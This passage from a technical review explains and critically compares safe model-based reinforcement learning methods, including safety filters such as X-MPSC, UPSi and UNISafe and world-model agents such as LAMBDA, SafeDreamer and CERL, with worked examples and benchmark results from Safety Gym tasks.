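3. It discards every sequence that breaks the constraint and keeps the 12 with the highest reward among the rest. If none is safe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. It fits a new normal distribution to the sequences it kept and repeats the process, normally up to eight times. It then applies the first action of the best sequence.

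The robust cross-entropy method rejects an action sequence if even one of its five networks predicts a hazard. Each network simulates the whole sequence by itself, so it plays the same role as a function sampled from a Gaussian process, but no theorem guarantees that any of the five is close to the true dynamics.

Liu and colleagues compared the robust method with two planners that used the same models but subtracted a penalty for unsafe states from the reward. In four Safety Gym navigation tasks, they counted violations over the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. On the easiest task for the simpler robot, the robust method had 16 violations, compared with 184 and 169 for the penalty planners. On the harder version, it had 231, compared with 746 and 601. It earned slightly less reward.

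Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to discarding unsafe sequences before fitting the new distribution. Near a hazard, most high-reward sequences may be unsafe despite the penalty, and fitting to them pulls the next round of samples towards the hazard. The experiment did not test the worst-case cost separately from this filtering, so it does not show how much that pessimism contributed.

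Without a terminal set, the agent doesn't check constraints beyond the eighth step. As with the short rollouts discussed earlier, a crash may appear in the plan only when the car can no longer avoid it. The terminal set from the start of this section would make the car brake 50 m from the wall, even with a one-step plan. Short plans do less harm in Safety Gym, where a robot that enters a hazard can drive out again. Liu and colleagues accept that an agent with no prior knowledge will violate constraints early in training, and they suggest future work on a cost model that predicts further ahead.

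Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, also plan by sampling action sequences and predicting their outcomes with an ensemble. During training, their planner rewards actions whose outcomes the networks disagree about, which helps the robot collect useful data. After training, it penalises uncertain predictions instead. This keeps the robot closer to situations the model predicts with more certainty, but a penalty does not ensure that the robot has a safe way to continue after the plan ends.

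### The price of planning at every step

The robust cross-entropy method can require about 160,000 network predictions to choose a single action (500 sequences × eight steps × five networks × eight rounds). Sampled GP functions also take a lot of computation. In Prajapat and colleagues' 2024 simulation of a car overtaking other vehicles, one round of optimisation on a powerful graphics card took 32 milliseconds with 20 functions and 111 milliseconds with 80. The car planned every 60 milliseconds using two rounds, which took 64 milliseconds on average, slightly too long for a real car to plan at that rate.

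Recent work still requires a safe return but makes the requirement less restrictive. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires every plan to end in a known safe set under all plausible dynamics. The agent does not have to go back to that set, because it can replace the plan before it gets there. To keep old plans valid as the model changes, the method counts dynamics as plausible only if they lie within the error bars of every model so far, so new data can shrink the plausible set but never enlarge it. The paper proves that the method eventually learns enough for near-optimal control, and demonstrates it on car racing and drone flight. Safety still depends on a known bound on the RKHS norm of every component of the dynamics, and on a hard limit on the noise.

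Vignola and colleagues avoid planning at every step by training a policy between episodes, enforcing the constraint under all sampled dynamics during training. But their method only guarantees a limit on the expected total cost of an episode, whereas MPC with a terminal set limits the state at every step.

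## How do safety filters correct the actions of a learning policy?

A safety filter checks each action a learning policy proposes and changes the action only if it cannot verify that the system will stay safe afterwards. The filter leaves the search for good behaviour to the policy, whereas a predictive controller has to find good behaviour and prove it safe in the same short plan. The policy can be any neural network, trained by any method, because the safety argument depends only on the filter.

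### The predictive safety filter

Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger introduced the predictive safety filter for linear systems in 2018 and published a version for nonlinear systems in 2021. It keeps the constraints of predictive control, including the terminal set, but replaces the reward with a distance. When the policy proposes an action a, the filter solves:

minimise ‖a − u₀‖² over all plans u₀, …, u_{H−1} that meet the constraints

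The filter then applies u₀. The later actions do not affect the objective, and the filter plans them only to verify that the system can still reach the terminal set after u₀. If a valid plan can start with the policy's action a, the distance is zero and the filter leaves a unchanged.

If the solver finds no valid plan, the filter follows the last plan it verified and then switches to the backup controller, as Koller and colleagues' agent does.

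Suppose a car is 52 m from a wall, travels at 20 m/s and makes ten decisions per second. Its brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², so the terminal set again contains every state in which the car is at least v²/8 from the wall. The policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². If the car held its speed, it would be 50 m from the wall at the next decision, on the edge of the terminal set, and any acceleration would take it outside. With a one-step plan, the filter therefore changes the acceleration to 0. The filter would have accepted a proposal to brake at 1 m/s². When the car is 50 m from the wall at the next decision, the filter makes it brake at the full 4 m/s².

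A one-step plan is enough here because the terminal set is large. If a parked car were the only state known to be safe, every plan would have to bring the car to a stop, which takes five seconds, or 50 steps.

### Certifying actions with five networks

The original filter needs a model of the system, which engineers usually derive from physics. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces this model with an ensemble of five probabilistic neural networks. Its filter, X-MPSC, searches for a single plan that is safe under all five networks' predictions. It predicts the plan's path with each network separately and surrounds each path with a tube of ellipsoids, whose width depends on the noise that network predicts. When the predicted paths differ, the tubes are farther apart, so the plan needs more room to keep them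 all within the safety constraints.

In the earlier braking example, the most pessimistic of the five networks predicts a deceleration of 4.25 m/s². X-MPSC would therefore start braking about 47 m from the wall, plus a margin for noise, compared with 50 m for error bars with β = 2. X-MPSC has no multiplier like β to widen the range beyond the networks' predictions. Its safety argument assumes that at every step at least one of the five tubes contains the true state. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model very strong, because a learned model is accurate only where it has data.

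They tested X-MPSC in simulation on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone. For each task, a cautious controller first collected 8,000 steps of data, which takes less than three minutes at 50 steps per second. X-MPSC then violated constraints significantly less often than most of the five constrained learning algorithms tested, although one of them did about as well on the drone. When they added a rough physical model to each network, with parameters 20% off, violations fell by about a factor of ten. They fell to zero on the pendulum and nearly to zero on the drone.

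The solver usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the arm it failed in about 39%. If it fails as many times in a row as a plan has steps, X-MPSC replaces its constraints with heavy penalties for violating them and no longer verifies that its actions are safe.

### Keeping the plan where the model is certain

X-MPSC does not stop the planner from exploiting errors in the model. UPSi, the filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues designed to prevent this, accepts only plans that stay where the ensemble is certain. It measures certainty with the matrix

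G = Σ̄(Σ̄ + Σ̂)⁻¹

where Σ̄ is the noise variance that the networks jointly predict and Σ̂ is the variance of their disagreement. The certainty of a state and action is the average of the diagonal entries of G, which lies between 0 and 1. The plan must keep it above a threshold ξ.

With a single state variable, G is the share of the total variance that comes from noise, as in Infoprop. In the braking example, G was 0.5 because the noise and the disagreement were both 0.5. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9 for the pendulum and the drone and 0.7 for the cart-pole. With a threshold of 0.9, the disagreement in the braking example could be at most 0.17.

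The measure has two weaknesses. First, it compares disagreement with noise, so a plan with the same disagreement of 0.5 would pass the 0.9 threshold if the noise had a standard deviation of 2, although the model's error could be just as large. Second, it averages over the state variables. If the networks disagreed completely about one of the drone's 12 variables, the average could still be as high as 11/12, or 0.92, and the plan would pass. The same could happen on the cart-pole, which has four variables and a threshold of 0.7, because the average could be as high as 0.75.

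Within the certain region, UPSi predicts a single tube. For one state variable, its half-width w grows at each step as follows:

w_{n+1} = |F|·w_n + √ε·σ̄ + e_n

F is the factor by which the system, including any feedback in the plan, stretches or shrinks small deviations. The term √ε·σ̄ is the largest noise the system can produce, where σ̄ is the predicted standard deviation. The last term, e_n, bounds the error from treating the dynamics as linear and the noise as constant within the tube. With several variables, UPSi encloses the sum of these parts in an ellipsoid.

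Disagreement among the networks does not appear in this formula. Koller and colleagues widen their ellipsoids to cover the model's epistemic uncertainty, whereas UPSi refuses to plan where that uncertainty is high and treats the model as correct everywhere else. The proof that the tube contains every state the system can reach therefore needs strong assumptions:

- Inside the certain region, the ensemble's average prediction is correct.
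- Each network predicts at least as much noise as the system really has, and the real noise has a known bound.
- The dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast their slope and the noise can change.

To guarantee safety throughout learning, UPSi also needs an initial controller that keeps the system in a safe terminal set and supplies enough data to make that set certain. The certain region must also never shrink as new data arrive.

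The most important assumption is the first, that the networks are right when they agree. Hot brakes would violate it if the model had no temperature input. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that it typically holds if the networks have enough capacity, but the networks in their filtering experiments had only two layers of 16 neurons.

In 100,000 simulations to test the tube, a cart-pole always stayed within the predicted sets. These simulations tested the formula under favourable conditions, with a highly accurate model and known values for all the constants.

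The filtering experiments used a simpler version of the filter, which the proof does not cover. This version leaves out the linearization error and the feedback, and checks certainty only along the centre of the tube. It also allows constraint violations but penalizes them heavily. On the drone, the tube covers only 40% of the predicted distribution. If the filter finds no new plan before the stored one runs out, it applies the policy's action unfiltered.

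This version had fewer violations than X-MPSC in the comparison described earlier. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations without giving totals, but they report how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and how often it intervened in evaluation episodes. The ranges below cover eight repetitions.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
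| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Actions changed, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Actions changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Time per decision, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often than X-MPSC and also found plans more often, despite having an additional constraint. One likely reason is that UPSi has to fit only one tube within the limits instead of five. Softened constraints also make it easier to find a plan, so the failure rates may not be strictly comparable. It may also have helped UPSi that the researchers tuned it for these tasks but kept X-MPSC's settings from its original paper.

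UPSi takes 10 to 26 seconds per decision, which is too slow to control a real drone. X-MPSC is also slow, and Gronauer and colleagues limited its networks to 20 neurons per layer because larger ones take longer to optimise through.

### Training a network to be the filter

Dyna-SAuR, from Eisele and colleagues, moves the computationally intensive search into training. It trains a filter on simulated rollouts and treats entering an uncertain region as a failure. During an episode, the filter only evaluates a network and solves a small optimisation problem, so the dynamics model can be much larger, with four layers of 200 neurons.

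For each state, the filter network outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1, which divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An action a is allowed if:

w·a ≥ b, where w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1)·‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The direction of u determines which side is allowed, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. For a cart whose motor can push with any force from −1 to 1, u = 0.75 gives w = 1 and b = 0.5, so the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5. If the policy proposes −1, the cart applies 0.5. With u = −0.25, the filter allows any force from −1 to 0.5.

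A single dividing line cannot represent every set of safe actions. If a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving left or right but not by going straight, the filter can allow only one of the two sides. Eisele and colleagues derive this representation for systems whose motion depends linearly on the action in each state, and they list extending it to other systems as future work.

The filter's value function also gives a lower bound on the expected time until the system fails or enters an uncertain region. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0 means an average of at least 69 steps, and a value of 90 means at least 298. The bound applies to the model if the network has learned the values correctly. A particular run can fail much sooner than the average.

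In the cart-pole task, the agent had to move the cart 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ended at 4.8. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per repetition and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On the walking robot, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that learns without a model.

The hundredfold reduction in failures does not count failures during the initial data collection. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walker, without safety constraints, and replaced every second action with a random one. The comparison methods received the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but a real robot could fall many times in 4 million steps. The walker needs so much data because the filter has to predict the effects of whole ranges of actions in a six-dimensional space.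 X-MPSC, by contrast, started with 8,000 steps collected using a safe controller.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

The filters so far work with physical quantities such as positions and angles. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter for robots that observe the world through cameras. A world model compresses the images into an internal state z and predicts how it changes. A learned function ℓ(z) is negative if z looks like a failure. Leaving out discounting, the filter's value function is:

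V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the lowest safety score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V would fall to a small margin or below after the policy's proposed action, a learned fallback policy takes over. This differs from the predictive filters, which change the proposed action as little as possible.

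The world model may predict that a dangerous action will turn out well. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a rectangular region that did not appear in the model's training data. The model predicted that a car driving into this region would jump to a safe place outside it, so a filter based on these predictions would allow the drive.

The proposed remedy, UNISafe, adds the model's epistemic uncertainty u to the state. Several networks predict the next internal state, and u measures how far their predicted distributions differ beyond the randomness each of them predicts. The safety score becomes:

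min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

The number κ only sets the scale. The score is negative if the state looks like a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε, so the fallback policy learns to avoid both. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out data.

The choice of ε strongly affects how well UNISafe detects unsafe states. In a test with a simulated car that had only driven safely, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it detected to 43%.

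In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The filter in the second row uses the same world model but ignores the model's uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
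| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler disagreement measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last row uses the variance of the networks' average predictions, which Seo and colleagues say does not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. This variant had a slightly lower failure rate than UNISafe, although they write that UNISafe's was the lowest. Chance could explain the difference. The variant's disadvantage is that it often prevented the robot from finishing. With UNISafe, the robot still failed in one of every five attempts, so UNISafe reduces risk but does not enforce a hard constraint.

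The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 recordings, of which 480 showed successful attempts, 90 showed the tower collapsing and 150 showed random movements without contact. A person controlling the arm remotely could still tilt and pull blocks freely, but the filter intervened when the movements became erratic. They also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe had a lower failure rate than the filter that ignores uncertainty. But a replay is a limited test because the recorded actions do not adapt when the filter changes the arm's path. A learning policy would adapt, and might keep searching for actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

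### What filtering does to learning

A filter changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose a cart's filter allows only pushes of at least 0.5. If the policy proposes −1, the filter replaces it with 0.5. The dynamics model must learn from the push of 0.5, because that is what moved the cart. The designer must still choose which of the two actions the policy should learn from.

X-MPSC records the applied action, so the data are correct, but they contain no example of what happens when the policy proposes −1. The agent's value network has to estimate the value of that action without such an example, and if the estimate is too high, the policy will keep proposing it.

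Dyna-SAuR records the proposed action for the policy and reduces the reward by the distance between the proposed and applied actions. The cart applies 0.5 whether the policy proposes −1 or 0.4, but the penalty is 1.5 for the first proposal and 0.1 for the second. Without this penalty, both proposals would earn the same reward, so training would not move the policy towards safe actions. However, the penalty also teaches the policy to avoid good actions that the filter wrongly forbids. Dyna-SAuR trains both networks from scratch in every round, so the policy can learn to use actions that a better filter allows. Neither paper compares its choice with the other's.

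Some policies continue to depend on their filter. On the drone, UPSi changed at least 81% of actions even in evaluation episodes. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the corrections may be tiny, so the executed actions may still be close to the ones the policy chose. But these rates are not evidence that the filter could be removed after training.

Filters can also be more cautious than necessary. In X-MPSC, a single network with a bad prediction can block a safe action, so larger ensembles are safer but more restrictive. Dyna-SAuR counteracts this by penalising long vectors u, which forbid more actions. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty on the cart-pole, the filter still worked well, but the agent earned less reward. The certain region was also smaller than necessary, because in cart-pole tests the model was accurate both throughout the region and in a considerably larger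 area around it.

The certain region can grow only where the filter lets the agent go. Networks' predictions often agree slightly beyond their data, so the agent can visit the edge of the region, collect data there and push the edge outwards. On the cart-pole, this extended the region from the centre of the track to the distant goal. On the walker, the region also grew, but the reward soon stopped improving. The agent visits the edge only when it expects reward there or when random exploration takes it there, so it may never cross a poorly modelled region that separates it from better behaviour. Eisele and colleagues consider slow expansion in high dimensions a limitation of their method and suggest that the agent should deliberately seek informative data.

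Expanding the terminal set too fast is also dangerous. X-MPSC expands this set to include the states from which it has found a plan, along with the states between them. It uses an older version of the set so that it does not immediately rely on plans that may be based on model errors. In tests on the pendulum, a longer delay before using the expanded set reduced both violations and reward. The cart-pole is harder because an upright pole falls unless the controller keeps correcting it. Expanding the set soon brings the agent into states where it cannot yet balance the pole, and it needs data from such states to learn how. Gronauer and colleagues describe collecting these data as an unsolved problem.

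## Does pessimism work when the model is a neural network trained on images?

Agents that learn a world model from camera images can stay within a cost budget in simulation, but the experiments do not show that pessimism is the main reason. One of the most successful agents, SafeDreamer, does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. The pessimistic agents also lack safety theorems like those for Gaussian processes.

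### Predicting costs from images

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. It also leaves out things that matter, such as how fast an obstacle is moving or what is behind the robot. Most agents in this section handle both problems with the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the world model used in a family of agents called Dreamer. The RSSM keeps a memory h of what has happened so far and a compressed description z of the current image. At each step it works as follows:

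1. A recurrent network updates h from the previous memory, description and action.
2. Another network predicts z from h alone, without the image.
3. An encoder computes z from h and the actual image.
4. Decoders use h and z to predict the image, the reward and the cost.

Training reduces the errors in the decoded image, reward and cost, and the mismatch between the predicted and encoded z. To generate a rollout, the agent predicts each new z from its previous prediction, without using the encoder, and chooses actions with its policy.

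These rollouts typically last 15 steps, while an episode lasts 1,000. The agent therefore also trains a cost value function V_c, often called a cost critic, to estimate the cost beyond the rollout. It combines the two as follows:

C_t = c_t + γ[(1 − w)·V_c(s_{t+1}) + w·C_{t+1}], with C_t = V_c(s_t) at the last step

Here s_t stands for h and z together, and c_t is the predicted cost of one step. The agent relies on the critic after a single step when w = 0, and only at the end of the rollout when w = 1. It estimates long-run reward in the same way. Because the model is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the predicted reward and cost, and adjust the policy accordingly.

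### LAMBDA: the worst of five world models

LAMBDA, the agent that As and colleagues built on the RSSM, adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training several copies of such a large network would take a lot of computation and memory, so LAMBDA uses SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian), which needs less of both. SWAG records the average and spread of the network's weights as they change during training, and uses these to define a normal distribution. A weight with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 might be 0.36 in one sample and 0.47 in another. Each sample of all the weights is a complete world model.

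LAMBDA repeats these steps 100 times per episode:

1. It draws 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps and updates the world model.
2. It samples five world models from the SWAG distribution.
3. From each of the 1,600 recorded states, it runs the policy for 15 steps in each of the five models.
4. It estimates the long-run reward and cost under each model, using the critics.
5. It keeps the largest of the five reward estimates and the largest of the five cost estimates.
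6. It uses these two numbers to update the critics and the policy.

That adds up to 12 million simulated steps for every real episode.

Suppose the five models predict costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30 for a policy. The average is 18.8, within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses the largest estimate, 30, and treats the policy as unsafe. It also uses the largest estimate for reward, which is optimistic and encourages the agent to try behaviour that might turn out well. The two estimates can come from different models.

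If the true cost were a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five models' estimates, the highest estimate would be too low one time in six. Searching for a good policy makes an underestimate more likely than that, as with the ten lanes. In the paper's pseudocode, each model's estimate also comes from a single random rollout, so the highest one may reflect bad luck in that rollout rather than a real difference between the models.

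To enforce the budget, LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which is a penalty that adjusts itself. When the constraint is active, the policy maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (μ/2)(J_c − d)²

and λ then changes to λ + μ(J_c − d), but never falls below zero. Take a predicted cost of 35, a budget of 25, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. Each extra unit of cost now counts as much as 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 units of reward, and λ rises to 0.2. If the predicted cost then drops to 20, λ falls to 0.15. The designer does not have to guess the right penalty in advance, which was one of Ray and colleagues' objections to fixed penalties.

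### LAMBDA's results in Safety Gym

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA five times on each of six Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25 and 64 × 64 images from the robot's viewpoint. The robot (Point, Car or the walking Doggo) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, and for 2 million on the other three tasks. The learning curves compare it with three model-free algorithms trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1.

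| Task | Reward, relative to PPO without constraints | Final cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.08 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.90 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.28 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.20 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 0.29 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.40 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the budget in all six tasks, which none of the comparison algorithms did. During training, however, its average cost exceeded the budget of 25 per 1,000 steps in five of the six. Its cost per training step averaged 0.47 times that of PPO without constraints. The corresponding figures were 0.40 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.41 for PPO-Lagrangian, which adjust a penalty in a similar way, and 0.64 for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the budget. LAMBDA was therefore no safer per step than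 the two Lagrangian methods, but it needs far fewer steps, so its total cost during training is lower.

LAMBDA's average reward, 1.53, was more than twice CPO's 0.70, but its lead comes entirely from DoggoGoal1. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, although CPO exceeded the budget in every task.

In PointPush1, LAMBDA never learned to push the box to the goal. A version of LAMBDA without constraints also failed, so caution was not the cause. The box hides the goal from the camera during the push, and when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. In the standard benchmark, the model-free algorithms receive simulated distance readings that pass through objects, so the box doesn't hide the goal from them.

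### SafeDreamer: no estimate of epistemic uncertainty

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds on DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer. It has a single world model and plans as if that model's predictions were correct.

In its basic version, SafeDreamer plans at every decision. It searches much as Liu and colleagues' robust planner does, with 500 sequences of 15 actions and six rounds, but it uses one model instead of five. To check a sequence, it extrapolates the predicted cost to a whole episode:

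(predicted cost over 15 steps / 15) × episode length < 2

For an episode of 1,000 steps, the predicted cost over the 15 steps must be below 0.03. A single predicted violation would be equivalent to a cost of 67 per episode. Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero because the cost network predicts small positive costs even in completely safe states, so every sequence might exceed a limit of zero.

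This check misses hazards more than 15 steps away, so a second version, OSRP-Lag, also subtracts λ times the critic's long-run cost estimate from a plan's reward. It adjusts λ according to the cost of real episodes, which means that accidents raise λ even if the model failed to predict them. LAMBDA adjusts λ using predicted costs, and would not raise it until the model had learned to predict such accidents. A third version, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy on 15-step rollouts as LAMBDA does, but with one model.

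On five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA after 2 million steps, with 94.3% less cost. On a simulated Formula One track, its cost per episode was 0.43, compared with 56.4 for DreamerV3 without constraints, but its reward was 25.3, compared with 32.2. In a car-racing game where skidding was the cost, the cost fell from 580 to 0.04, while the reward fell only from 775 to 763.

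SafeDreamer's results show that an agent can reach nearly zero cost in these tasks without estimating epistemic uncertainty. SafeDreamer's cost depended heavily on the size of its internal state and on whether training included image reconstruction, so an accurate model of the hazards seems to matter a great deal. The comparison with LAMBDA does not show that pessimism is useless, because Huang and colleagues reran LAMBDA with a budget of 2 instead of the 25 in its original experiments, and LAMBDA uses an older world model.

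### CERL: staying within the budget during training

LAMBDA exceeds the budget during training even though it is pessimistic from the start. One likely reason is that λ starts at one millionth, so the estimated cost, however high, hardly affects the policy until λ has grown.

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, replaced the Lagrangian with a log barrier. Their agent, CERL, evaluates the policy in every member of an ensemble of RSSMs, takes the highest cost Ĵ_c, and maximises:

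J_r + η·ln(d − Ĵ_c)

The barrier term, η log(d − Ĵ_c), falls to minus infinity as the estimated cost Ĵ_c approaches the budget d. At the margin, one more unit of cost lowers the objective as much as losing η/(d − Ĵ_c) units of reward. With η = 1, that is 0.05 when the policy is 20 below the budget, 0.2 when it is 5 below, and 2 when it is 0.5 below. The optimiser also shrinks its steps near the boundary to prevent violations, whereas a Lagrangian method responds after they occur.

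The barrier needs an initial policy within the budget. The optimiser's guarantee also requires smooth dynamics and unbiased gradients, and As, Krause and Sukhija acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to check in practice.

The experiments with CERL used images, three tasks with the Point robot and extra obstacles, a budget of 25, five repetitions and 5 million steps. CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to come within it. LAMBDA did slightly better than CERL at the end of one task. The learning curves show the median of the five repetitions, so some repetitions may have exceeded the budget, and the budget limits only expected cost.

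LAMBDA and CERL both use the highest cost estimate, but this pessimism alone did not keep LAMBDA safe during training. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and Andreas Krause believe that CERL's new optimiser was crucial, but they also replaced SWAG with an ensemble and did not test the two changes separately.

### SPOWL and MUARL: planning without reconstructing observations

An agent can also learn a compressed state without learning to reconstruct what it observes. The planner in *TD-MPC2* (2023) works with such a state. It scores each sampled action sequence by the predicted rewards over H steps plus Q, a learned estimate of the reward beyond them:

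R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·R_{H−1} + γ^H·Q

SPOWL, from Latyshev and colleagues, adds costs to this planner. It works with distance sensors and joint readings instead of images. Its dynamics model is a single deterministic network, so SPOWL does not estimate epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics. It does use ensembles to predict costs, taking the highest prediction for the immediate cost and the average for the long-run cost.

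SPOWL's planner sets its cost limit from the current policy. It first simulates the policy several times, then keeps only plans with at least the policy's average reward and at most its average cost. If the policy's simulated cost averages 0.8, a plan with a cost of 0.7 is within the limit. Once the policy's average falls to 0.1, the planner rejects that plan. This avoids having to choose one limit for the whole of training, but the limit is loose while the policy is unsafe.

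Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, which ignores costs, after 5 million steps. Each entry gives the reward and then the cost per episode:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
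| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 |

SafeDreamer's zero costs are less impressive than they look because every episode starts in a safe place, so a robot that never moves would also have zero cost in most of these tasks. SPOWL earned far more reward with a small cost, though its cost per step during training was higher than SafeDreamer's on four of the six tasks. Huang and colleagues had reported much better rewards for SafeDreamer with images, the setting they mainly designed it for, so its weak results here may not carry over to that setting.

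MUARL, the agent in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds an uncertainty estimate to TD-MPC2. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts an outcome along with its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One pass through one network takes much less compute than running five networks. In a common version, the network also outputs a number ν, which works like a count of similar past observations, and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. With a noise variance of 0.25 and ν = 25, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1.

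MUARL's planner penalises both predicted cost and model uncertainty, each with its own self-adjusting multiplier. In a navigation task with a simulated car, its uncertainty estimate detected unfamiliar situations much better than an ensemble did. On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, its variants satisfied the constraints more often and had lower total costs than the model-free and model-based methods they were compared with. These results do not separate the benefit of the uncertainty penalty from that of the cost penalty.

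*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes a more formal approach, planning with a margin around each predicted path in the compressed state space and using conformal prediction to set error bounds.

### How much does pessimism contribute?

The five agents treat uncertainty very differently:

| Agent | Estimate of epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics | How the agent limits cost |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Five samples from SWAG | Highest estimate, augmented Lagrangian |
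| CERL | Ensemble of world models | Highest estimate, log barrier |
| SafeDreamer | None | Single estimate, planning limit or Lagrangian |
| SPOWL | None | Limit based on the policy's own cost, augmented Lagrangian |
| MUARL | Evidential network | Separate penalties on cost and uncertainty |

Much of LAMBDA's reward and speed comes from the world model itself. Without the constraint, LAMBDA solved most of the same tasks, and in three of them it earned no more reward than the constrained version.

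The critics also matter. As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's policy with Liu and colleagues' short-horizon planner, kept the same world model, and got considerably worse results. LAMBDA had learned to turn until it could see the goal, while the planner, which had no critics, often failed to find it. Huang and colleagues gave a 15-step planner the real simulator in place of a learned model. It still struggled to stay safe among PointButton1's moving obstacles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a cost critic. This planner had no model error, so pessimism about the dynamics could not have helped it.

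To test the role of uncertainty, As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five sampled models. LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher reward, and the averaging version failed to solve PointButton1. But averaging removes the optimism about reward as well as the pessimism about cost. An agent that fails to solve a task may have explored too little, so the missing optimism could explain some of the difference in reward. Averaging only the costs would have separated the two effects.

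Latyshev and colleagues ran a cleaner test, but it concerned pessimism about long-run cost estimates rather than about the dynamics. SPOWL's policy was generally safer when they trained it against the highest cost estimate in the ensemble instead of the average. In PointGoal2 and PointPush1, however, using the highest estimate reduced the reward without making the policy safer.

Pessimism also depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles are limited as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in the world model that LAMBDA and CERL use.

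*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on uncertainty. Planners that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics crashed in 34% of cases, compared with 26% for planners that did not. The paper's other main test used 200 episodes. If each of these figures also comes from 200 episodes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The correlation between uncertainty and risk was below 0.15, which is stronger evidence that the penalty was a poor proxy for risk.

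A penalty on uncertainty can backfire. Suppose a car has often driven close to a wall but has never crossed the empty car park beside it. Its model is accurate near the wall and uncertain in the car park, so the penalty pushes the car towards the wall. An agent that uses the worst-case cost avoids this problem. Its model may not predict exactly where the car will end up in the car park, but if no plausible position is near an obstacle, the highest predicted cost is zero.

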